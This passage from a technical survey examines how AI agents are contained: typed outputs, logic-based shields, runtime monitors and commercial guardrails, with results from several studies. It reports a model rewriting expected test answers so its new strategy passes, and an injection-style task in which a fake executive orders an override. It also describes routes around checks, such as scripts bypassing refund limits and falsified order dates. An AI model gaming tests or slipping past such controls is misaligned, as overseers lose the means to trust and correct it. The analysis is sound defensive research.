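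Jac, a programming language based on Python, has choice points built in, as ALisp did. *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CodeAgent, which repairs software in four phases: planning, exploring, editing and verifying. The program's code sets the phases, the links between them, the tools available in each, and the maximum number of phases in a run. The model does the work within each phase and, after verifying, chooses whether to edit again or finish. Across five applications, versions written with OpenAI's software kit needed 1.8 to 8.7 times as much code for the AI-related parts as the Jac versions. On quality, the Jac versions scored between 3.2 points lower and 4.4 points higher than the OpenAI versions. The evaluation measured programming effort, speed and quality, but did not test whether Jac prevents harm.

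In *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026), the model makes its main choice before the workflow starts. It selects an approved diagram, fills in its parameters and launches it. A separate engine then runs the steps and consults the model again only if the diagram includes a step that calls for it. The model may also propose new diagrams or edit existing ones.

In a year-long pilot of an early GraphFlow prototype at three clinical sites, 97.08% of 8,728 runs completed. The prototype lacked the component meant to prove properties of diagrams. A run counted as complete once it had created an order in the patient-record system, whatever happened later in the patient's care, so the figure measures the reliability of one connection to an outside system. Many runs failed because a clinician lacked permission to place the order, and in some of those cases the access controls may have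 been working as intended.

### How much a choice point lets through

Even when every effect passes through the program, as the coverage premise requires, how tightly the program constrains the model depends on how many different outputs the program accepts at each choice point. If it accepts N outputs, the model's answer carries at most log₂ N bits. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can carry up to 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits.

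The shop can examine four branches one by one, but with 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers it has to reason about what the next step could do with any of them. This is sometimes easy. If the model also sets the size of a refund, from one cent to $50, there are 5,003 possible outputs, or about 12 bits, but a single check on the amount covers all the refunds. Width measures how much there is to check, not how much damage is possible, since one bit is enough to approve a ruinous payment. Width also accumulates over successive steps, so twenty choices among four options allow about a trillion routes, although many of them may end in the same state.

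The hand-written program no longer fixes the system's behaviour when a later step runs the model's text as code. Suppose the shop adds a step in which the model writes a short script to calculate a partial refund and the scaffold runs it. The script can do anything that the interpreter and its account permit, even though the workflow still looks like a fixed sequence of boxes on a diagram. If the account can reach the payment service, the script can bypass the $50 check. Limits on the script then have to come from outside it, for example from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the script can reach.

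A prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. If one model summarises a customer's message and a second model acts on the summary, an injection in the message can reach the second model through the summary. What the injection can do then depends on the second model's tools.

Such wide choice points are common. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 917 outputs from 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. Of these outputs, 48% could influence which operations ran or were themselves run, and 40% of that group were free text. The agents ran 66 of the outputs as code. Including outputs that reach a decision through another model raises the 48% to 54%. Most of the outputs that could affect a decision went only to the program or to other models, so no user saw them first.

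Most agents check their models' outputs, but often only their form. Weng and colleagues found code checks before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 5.3% of sites met every requirement the researchers derived from the call's purpose. Other analysts might derive somewhat different requirements, and many of the gaps affected quality rather than security. The researchers judged 17% of the gaps exploitable. Some requirements called for making a violation impossible, for instance by never giving the model a certain tool. The agents did this for only 25% of those requirements, which is more worrying for containment. For most of the others, they relied on a check in code, which can contain mistakes.

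A typed output narrows a choice point because the program accepts the model's answer only in a declared form, such as a whole number or one of four labels. In a proposition they call runtime containment, Dantanarayana and colleagues state that a successful call in Jac returns a value of the declared type, the runtime executes only tools listed for that call, and a model-guided choice schedules at most k of the listed next steps. As with Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, the result follows almost directly from the design, since the runtime converts each answer to the declared type and refuses or ignores anything not on the lists. Dantanarayana and colleagues add that an answer of the right type may still be wrong.

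The model in CodeAgent can still do a lot within these limits. Its choice between editing again and finishing carries one bit, but each phase also returns a summary of type "string", which can contain any text, and later phases read it. The editing phase changes source files, and the verifying phase runs tests on the changed software, which can execute code the model has just written. All of this complies with the proposition. The model's possible effects on the computer therefore depend on the environment in which the tests run, and the types guarantee nothing about that environment.

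### When a model writes the workflow

A language model can also write the workflow, including any limits in it. Xu and colleagues have a model draft their artifact-driven workflows. The finished script still offers some protection because it does not change as cases arrive, so a misleading document cannot add a step to it. The drafts average about nine steps, few enough for a person to review, but Xu and colleagues automate the review. Ordinary code verifies that every artifact a step reads will be available. Language models then compare the draft with the original procedure, part by part and on simulated cases. In one example, this comparison caught a draft that checked whether a referral existed but not whether it came from a qualified source. Leaving out the comparison lowered success by 16 points, but including it cannot guarantee that a draft has kept every safeguard in the original.

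GraphFlow's planned review is stricter. Morris and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and plan to add an automation to the shared library only after a proof checker confirms that it meets its specification. The model may also propose the specification, so people are responsible for deciding whether it is right. If nobody examines the specification closely, an automation can pass the proof checker because its specification requires too little.

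Tests raise the same problem. Qi and colleagues accept a model-written function once it passes the caller's tests, which is reasonable if the model cannot change them. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a model more freedom by letting GPT-5.5 revise programs that play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Each program stayed fixed during a game, and between games the model studied the records and edited the code. After 725 revisions, the programs ranked first in their competition. Ordinary code made nearly all the final decisions. In the games that Fu and colleagues analysed in detail, the programs did not consult a language model about their moves, although a language model had written the strategy they followed.

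The competition rewarded players only for their own payoff, and the model wrote strategies to maximize it. One strategy is to build a buyer's trust and then sell them a low-quality product. The game allows this tactic, which would be fraud in the shop. A reviewer could at least find the rule in the code and delete it.

Of the 527 revisions that changed strategy code, 493 also changed tests. This is often good practice, because a new test can protect a correct decision from later edits. But one revision also changed the expected answer in two existing tests from "reject" to "accept" to match the new strategy. If those tests had been the shop's safety limits, the integrity premise would have failed. Fu and colleagues also caution that a revision's description of a validation step does not prove that the validation ran.

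A model can write the program structure itself and still be contained if people write the rules and the model cannot alter whatever enforces them. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a model writes a new program for each request in Haskell, a language whose types describe a program's effects as well as its result. The program runs only if it fits the type the developer chose. A program whose type is simply "whole number" can calculate but cannot open a file or contact a server. For a bibliography assistant, the developer can define a type that lets programs write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The model can still search, sort and filter as it likes. It can also call another model, whose programs must obey the same restrictions or stricter ones.

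Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case, in which a model obeys an attacker completely. They removed the original task from any subordinate model that received data containing an attack, leaving it only the data. With rules that tracked where data came from, the system resisted the attack in all 735 runs for each of four models. Without the rules, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded. The rules also blocked legitimate work. Depending on the model, the system completed 294 to 351 tasks with them and 494 to 558 without them. The guarantee covers only what the types express. A bibliography assistant can still select irrelevant papers from DBLP, and a program of type "whole number" can run forever.

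## Shields that check each action against a formal rule

A $50 limit per refund applies to each call separately, so a support agent that makes 200 calls can pay out $10,000 without breaking it. Many of the shop's rules concern sequences of actions, such as how much the agent has already paid out, or whether it identified the customer before opening an order. A shield, which blocks or replaces actions that would break a formally stated rule, can enforce these rules. Reinforcement learning researchers developed shields for robots and games, and others have since built similar systems for language-model agents.

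### Rules on single actions and on sequences

Shield designers usually write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step", X "at the next step", F "at some step from now on", and U "until". The limit per call is

G(refund → amount ≤ 50).

A $200 ceiling on the running total is

G(refund → total + amount ≤ 200),

where "total" is what the agent has paid so far. This rule permits four full refunds and blocks the fifth. A permission policy that looks only at a tool's arguments can enforce the limit per call, but the ceiling requires memory.

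An automaton, a simple machine whose current state records what matters about the past, supplies that memory. If every refund is $50, the automaton needs five states, for totals of $0, $50, $100, $150 and $200. Each refund moves it to the next state, and the last state allows no more refunds. If refunds can be any number of cents, it needs 20,001 states, and a programmer would store the current state as one number. Either version is small enough to test completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

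### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only observes a program and stops it before a forbidden step. Its decision can depend on the steps taken so far and the one about to happen, but not on what the program will do later or might have done instead.

Let P(σ) mean that an execution σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

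1. The rule judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. If a finite execution τ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: ¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for every σ. Otherwise the monitor might let τ pass in the hope of a later repair, and the program might end before making it.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps: if ¬P(σ), then some finite beginning of σ is already unacceptable.

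Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The $200 ceiling is one, and Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on a program's history are, in general, safety properties too.

A monitor cannot enforce some reasonable rules exactly. Suppose a shop wants one customer's data to have no influence on messages to another. Whether a message reveals the data depends partly on what the message would have been if the data had been different, and a monitor observes only one execution. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending any message after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

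A monitor also cannot ensure that a customer who is owed money eventually gets it. Any unfinished conversation might still end in payment, so there is never a moment when the rule has definitely been broken. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service, and a monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except delivering it, but the provider can comply by doing nothing. Adding a deadline in seconds makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps.

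Schneider's result limits what such monitors can do but does not guarantee that a particular monitor works. The monitor must see every relevant step (the coverage premise), and the program must be unable to alter the monitor (the integrity premise). The ban on sending after reading works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. Memory can also be a problem, because a rule that compares a number with the sum of all its earlier values may need an ever-larger counter. The shop's rule avoids this because the total never exceeds $200.

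Stopping the program is the simplest response to a forbidden step. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes later designs that can also suppress actions or insert new ones, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Shields belong to this line of work and can replace one action with another.

### How a shield plans ahead

A monitor that waits until an agent is about to break a rule sometimes acts too late. Suppose the shop adds a rule that whenever the agent approves a return, its next action must be to refund $20 for postage. If the agent approves a return when the total is $190, it hasn't broken a rule yet, but refunding the postage would exceed the $200 ceiling and doing anything else would break the new rule. The monitor can stop the agent at that point, but the customer is left with an approved return and no postage refund. To avoid this, the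 monitor would have to block the approval whenever the total is above $180.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) make the same point about learning systems in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. Most monitors examine only past steps and ignore what the environment could do next, so they may intervene too late to prevent harm, for example by braking a car when it can no longer stop before a cliff.

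Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute in advance which actions still leave a way to keep the rule. In one of their examples, an agent controls the valve that fills a hot-water tank and learns to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. They build the shield in five steps:

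1. They write the rule in temporal logic, with one step per second. The water level gives G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). For the valve, G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and a matching formula covers opening.
2. They translate the rule into an automaton that enters an error state when the rule is broken.
3. They describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction has to include everything the real tank can do, but it needs no probabilities and no information about energy use.
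4. They combine the two automata into a game with 602 states. At each step, one player picks an observation on behalf of the environment, and the other picks an action for the agent.
5. They solve the game for its winning region W, the set of states from which the agent's player can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. One can find W by starting with all the safe states, removing each state from which the environment can force the play out of the set, and repeating until nothing changes.

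If δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows from state g after observation l and action a, the shield permits a exactly when δ(g, l, a) lies in W. For the tank, the agent therefore may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve stays open for three seconds and can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain before a closed valve may open again.

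The game treats every possible outcome alike, however improbable. In Parr and Russell's slippery maze with the added stairwell, both "right" and "down" can move the agent one square right or one square down. If the program offers only those two actions, a series of unlucky moves can take the agent into the stairwell from any square above and to the left of it. None of those squares is in the winning region, so no shield can protect an agent that starts on one.

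Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built this way always leaves the agent at least one action, and that the agent can break the rule only after the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns or chooses actions, so it supports a containment claim as long as the abstraction is correct. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of breaking the rule that no later choice could remove.

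### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. They suit different agents, but both keep the environment within the same winning region.

A preemptive shield requires an agent that can choose from a changing list of allowed actions, while a post-posed shield can be attached to a finished policy trained without one. When a post-posed shield blocks an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version replaces it with an arbitrary safe action, which may not serve the user well. In the shop, ending the conversation might satisfy every rule and still be a poor substitute for a refund. To reduce this problem, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The shield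 makes its own choice only if every ranked action is unsafe.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer must decide whether to penalise the agent for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may choose unsafe actions either way, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. It moved three pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Building the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

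They also shielded an agent that played *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded agent never broke the rules and scored about as well as it did without a shield. The agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The experiment shows that a shield works when it has access to the true state, as the accuracy premise requires. A real submarine would have to measure that state with instruments.

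### When the model or the measurements are wrong

An error in the abstraction can invalidate the safety proof. In the water tank example, if up to 3 litres per second can flow in rather than 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 96, 99 and then 102. The mistake is detectable from the first of these readings, but by then the agent can prevent an overflow only by closing the valve too early.

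In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the abstraction leads to what they call a paradise state, in which the agent's player has won the game whatever happens next. The shield then permits every action from that point on. This makes sense in the proof, since a shield can't guarantee safety in an environment that nobody described, but a cautious engineer would stop the system instead, provided that stopping is safe. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method with a similar property, Justified Speculative Control, which lets the learner choose actions that the safety proof had ruled out once the environment departs from the proof's model.

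Measurement errors have the same effect. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the shield may let the valve open at a true level of 95, and the tank can overflow. A designer who knows the gauge may be off by up to 2 litres can treat each reading as a range and forbid opening above 91. This stricter shield restores the guarantee, but only if the error stays within 2 litres. In the shop, a refund missing from the ledger is such an error. If one $50 refund goes unrecorded, the agent can pay $250 under a $200 ceiling.

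If every action carries some risk of an accident, a strict shield may block them all. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which estimate the chance that each action will follow the rule and block actions whose chance is below a threshold. Researchers used this method with 43 rules for 31 Atari games, looking a limited number of steps ahead, and produced the safest agents then available for those games. But such a shield supports only a claim about how likely the agent is to follow the rule, and the small risks it permits add up over many actions.

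*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns the probabilities of moving between states from records of earlier runs. One of its models describes a household robot with a stove. In 31 of the 184 recorded transitions that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, the stove was on at the next step. The monitor uses such frequencies to estimate the chance that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls too low. In tests with household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the original task completion. The strictest setting, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. Human experts had to define which states were unsafe. The frequencies describe the recorded agent, so they may be misleading if someone replaces the model or manipulates its input.

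Shields can also adapt when the rules or the equipment change. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, built dynamic shields that a user can modify while a robot is running, for example by adding a wall to avoid. If a motor fails, the shield adjusts to the actions that are still available. It can also enforce rules that require the robot to keep doing something, such as returning to a charging station. When the robot is due to make progress on such a task, the shield raises the probability of moves that advance it, and an adjustable parameter determines by how much. Raising the parameter takes the robot to the charger more often but moves its behavior further from the policy that earns the most reward.

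This doesn't contradict Schneider's result, because his monitor could only stop a program, whereas a dynamic shield helps choose the actions and uses a graph of the states they can lead to. The shield doesn't need probabilities or rewards, but its graph must be correct. Anand and colleagues leave approximate graphs to future research. Letting users change the rules during operation also makes the integrity premise harder to satisfy, since anyone who can remove a wall from the shield's map can send the robot through it.

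### Rule checks for language-model agents

Nobody has a complete model of what customers and software tools might do, so rule checks for language-model agents rely mostly on the record of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system in which developers write rules about the sequence of calls, their arguments and results, and the current state of the tools. One rule for a shop lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the user, and only if that user owns the order. Another permits refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

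When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then looks for a way to continue the conversation without breaking any rule. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. It can return to the start of the faulty call if the model's word-by-word probabilities are accessible, but with commercial models it has to prompt again from the beginning. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver runs out of time, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

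Kamath and colleagues proved that if the record complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, adding that call keeps the record compliant. As with Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, the proof is short, because Agent-C returns only calls that the solver has accepted. They also proved that every conversation that ends normally complies with the rules. If a required follow-up is missing when the model tries to finish, Agent-C records an error instead, but it can't make the model perform the follow-up.

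Agent-C's check is weaker than solving a game, because its solver accepts an action if just one possible future is favourable, whereas a shield considers every response the environment might make. Suppose a postage refund must later follow each approved return, and Agent-C reads the running total from the payment system. When the total is $190, the solver can accept an approval because the total might be lower by the time the postage is due. If it isn't, Agent-C will refuse the postage refund to keep the shop within its ceiling, and the conversation will end in an error.

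Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 in which the user sought something forbidden. Agents with Agent-C followed the rules in every run and never completed a harmful task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 29% of the shop's harmful tasks, although its instructions contained the policy. Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary shop tasks that this model completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5%. For the much weaker Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

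The 100% compliance mainly confirms that the software works as the theorem predicts. The absence of harm is more informative, because Kamath and colleagues listed the malicious actions for each task separately from the rules. But there were only 34 tasks, and even if they were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

The guarantee also depends on the record being current and accurate. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the state of the tools. Otherwise, two refund requests could both pass a check against the same outdated total, as in the shop's $140 payout. Some of their rules also require the user's confirmation, which the agent records by calling a special tool. Since the tool only makes a note, a model could call it without having asked the user, and the rule would still be satisfied.

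### Contracts and plans in Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that brings back some of the planning that a shield does. The system uses two kinds of rule. A contract specifies what must be true before a call to a particular tool and what will be true afterwards. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification covers a sequence of calls. One for an airline permits a cancellation only after a check shows that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip.

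The model first writes a plan in a small formal language with steps, branches and conditions. A program verifier then checks every path through the plan, using contracts that specify what each call may return. These contracts serve as Soteria's model of the environment. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the booking is less than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects this plan before any tool runs because it doesn't check whether any flights have already been taken. The model can try up to eight more times to repair a plan. If none passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

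The agent doesn't have to follow its plan, so a monitor also checks every call against the contracts and the policy. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent which steps remain. If a tool returns something that its contract excludes, Soteria aborts the task, which is safer than a shield that permits everything once its model has failed. But the tool has already run by then, so aborting can't undo what it did.

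On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria complied with its rules every time, while no competing method exceeded 93% in any comparison. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of the shop tasks without a violation, compared with 47% with the best alternative. The results were less favourable on a set of long tasks involving files and documents, where the same model completed 19% with Soteria. Without any guard, it completed 30%, but only 12% without breaking a rule.

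He and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They found that the verified plans help the agent finish its work, while the monitor guarantees compliance. With verified plans but no monitor, compliance on the airline tasks was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both to 100%.

### Who writes the rules

None of these proofs establishes that the rules are the right ones. Alshiekh and colleagues start from a rule and an abstraction that an engineer has already written. Schneider relies on the rule's author to identify every operation the rule should cover. Kamath and colleagues themselves translated the shop's and the airline's written policies into Agent-C's language.

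They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set of rules from the shop's policy. In a test with Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks, these rules led to the same compliance and task completion as the handwritten ones, though they differed from them and tended to contain unnecessary checks. This is encouraging, but the test included no users trying to exploit gaps in the rules, which is when a missing rule is most likely to matter.

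He and colleagues had a model draft Soteria's rules, then compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause and formalised missing rules by hand. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 24 to 41 formulas. When they audited the results, they still found wrong or missing rules, which they corrected. The reported 100% compliance is therefore with rules that people improved after seeing agents at work. A shop that introduces such a system would need a similar trial period, during which the system would guarantee compliance only with rules that may still contain mistakes.

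Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language describes whole planning problems, which may be harder to translate than a rule about refunds. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as very weak, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

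They also found that runtime guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and that safe actions don't guarantee a successful task. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The study tested only models with 9 and 20 billion parameters. Agents often failed to recover after a refusal, and the paper proposes that a checker should return a safe way forward along with the refusal. Agent-C and Soteria both give the agent more help after a blocked call, which may partly explain their better results.

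*The Verifier Tax* also recommends rejecting any identifier, such as an order number, that no earlier tool call returned. Ordinary code can enforce this rule from the record of tool calls alone, without knowing the shop's policy. The rule would stop a model from using an invented order number, but not from refunding the wrong order among those it has looked up.

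## Guardrail frameworks and lists of permitted tools

Developers who don't want to write temporal logic can add a ready-made guardrail, which checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Vendors sell three kinds of product under this name. Some rely only on an instruction in the model's own prompt. Others use a classifier, which is a second model trained or prompted to recognise unwanted content. The rest use fixed code outside the model to compare each tool call with a list or a rule.

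The shop could try to enforce its $50 refund limit with a sentence in the support agent's prompt, a second model that judges whether each refund looks reasonable, or code that compares the amount with $50 before forwarding the call. Only the comparison in code supports a containment claim, because its result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Classifiers

*Llama Guard* is a language model that sorts text into categories of harm. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the model's verdicts are not guaranteed to be reliable, because they depend on how well it understands the categories and how accurately it predicts.

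Test results for classifiers vary widely with the attack. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested PromptArmor, which has an ordinary language model clean suspicious text before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in emails, bank records and similar data, PromptArmor cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 0.8%. On AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps, it cut the rate only from 76.3% to 60.3%. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested three other detectors on AgentDojo and found that they missed many injections and raised many false alarms. They suggest that such detectors may do well on data that resembles their training data, which attackers have no reason to supply.

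### NeMo Guardrails, from dialogue rules to tool checks

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, presented an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia that sits between the user and the language model. Developers write rules in a language called Colang, mostly as dialogue flows, such as "when the customer asks for a refund, ask for the order number". The toolkit handles each message in three steps:

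1. The model summarises the message in a short phrase, such as "ask for refund". Its prompt includes similar examples that the toolkit has looked up in the developer's rules.
2. If the phrase matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow. If not, the model decides what to do next.
3. The model writes the reply.

A flow can call ordinary Python code, such as a check on a refund amount. But the flow that handles refund requests starts only if the model summarises the message in the expected way, so whether the program reaches the check depends on a learned decision. If a customer asks the shop to "make this right", the model may produce a summary that no flow covers, and then the model chooses the next step.

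The toolkit's original safety checks also relied on a language model, using one prompt to judge whether the user's message was an attack and another to judge whether the reply was harmful. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two checks together blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, compared with 93% without them. They also blocked 2% of harmless requests. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

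The current version, 0.24.1, covers more of an agent's work. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks on user input, retrieved documents, dialogue, tool calls and output, and describes input and output checks as the most common. A newer engine, IORails, adds a check on tool calls that doesn't use a model. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, the application sends the conversation and a list of tool definitions to the engine, which forwards them to the model. When the model proposes a call, the engine checks that the tool is on the list and that the arguments fit the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. The application then runs the tool and returns the result. The engine checks that the result belongs to an earlier call before passing it to the model, but doesn't check whether its text contains an injection.

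This is an allowlist that also checks arguments, and it fails safely because a violation or an unreadable call blocks the request. If the shop's refund schema caps the amount at $50, the engine will block a call for $51, whatever led the model to make it.

But developers can lose this protection without noticing. The engine is experimental and off by default. If a developer misspells the name of the tool check in the configuration, the toolkit falls back to its older engine, runs none of the new tool checks and only logs a warning. A stricter setting makes it raise an error instead. The application also supplies the list of tools and can switch the check off for a single request, so its code is part of the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe fixes for two related bugs. The toolkit had treated some unreadable verdicts from its content classifier as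 passes, and one of its interfaces had reported a pass when the requested checks could not run.

### AgentCore and rules at a gateway

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that puts coded checks in a gateway between agents and their tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends putting these checks in a gateway rather than in each tool, because security rules scattered across many tools are hard to audit.

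When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out any that its rules would always refuse. When the agent then proposes a call, the gateway evaluates the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments against rules in a language called Cedar. It forwards the call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. A sample rule from AWS, condensed, reads:

```
permit  process_refund
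when    user is "refund-agent" and amount < 500
```

Cedar has no loops and no memory, which makes its rules easy to analyse. AWS's software can prove that a rule permits everything or nothing, or that two rules conflict. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In one example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit changes the exception to "limited-edition products in orders of more than 200". The software reports the new version as more permissive because it allows the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

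The analysis can't check whether a rule matches what its author wanted. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less" requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but the gateway would also enforce a rule that was mistakenly too permissive.

The rules also depend on where their facts come from. The user's identity arrives in a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the call's arguments. This doesn't matter for the refund amount, because the tool pays the same amount that the gateway checks. But another of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it takes that date from the call's arguments. A model could therefore get an old order refunded by supplying a recent date, unless the refund tool looks up the true date itself.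 The rule is deterministic and runs outside the model, but it fails on the accuracy premise.

AWS has since added classifiers to the same layer. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that the gateway can screen calls and results for prompt injection and sensitive data. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, rules in a second language, Dogwood, can depend on a classifier's score and on earlier calls in the session. A rule that forbids a refund when the score looks suspicious can only remove permissions, so the shop's $50 limit holds even if the classifier is always wrong. But if a rule permits larger refunds when the score looks safe, a classifier error can let through a refund above $50.

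The gateway's rules apply only to calls that go through it, so an agent with a direct connection to the payment service can bypass them all. The gateway also has a test mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. If a shop forgets to turn this mode off, the gateway will log the refunds it should block but still let them through.

### A test of prompts against a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares an allowlist in the prompt with one in code. The agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to services. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services and labelled each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. In the code version, a proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and shows the model only the tools in its permitted domains. The proxy checks again when the model makes a call,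 in case it names a tool it was never shown.

The test consists of 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its domain. Some contain a direct or implied request for the forbidden operation. Others contain a claim of special authority, or a harmless request followed by a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model was shown between 71 and 182 tools and had to call one of them.

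Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the unfiltered condition, the model saw the tools of both domains and was not told which were forbidden. In the prompted condition, it saw the same tools and received a list of those it was allowed to use, with an instruction not to use any others. In the last condition, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

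| Model | No filter | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The unfiltered rates show how readily a model picks whichever tool best fits the request. They don't measure disobedience, since nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden. The prompted rates are better evidence against relying on instructions, because up to 37% of the attempts still got through, and the rate varied ninefold between two small models of similar size. Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the allowlist and 22% with it.

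Forcing the model to call a tool probably inflated some of these figures. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the allowlist in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Uppala tried only one prompt for the allowlist, and newer models may follow the allowlist more closely. A better model or prompt would lower the rates in the middle column, but someone would still have to measure them again after each change.

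The zeros follow from the design and would be the same for any model. They rest on several assumptions:

- The service that issues the identity tokens is trustworthy, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- Nobody has tampered with the registry, and every tool has the right label.
- The agent has no route to the tools except through the proxy.
- No permitted tool hands the work to another agent with wider permissions.

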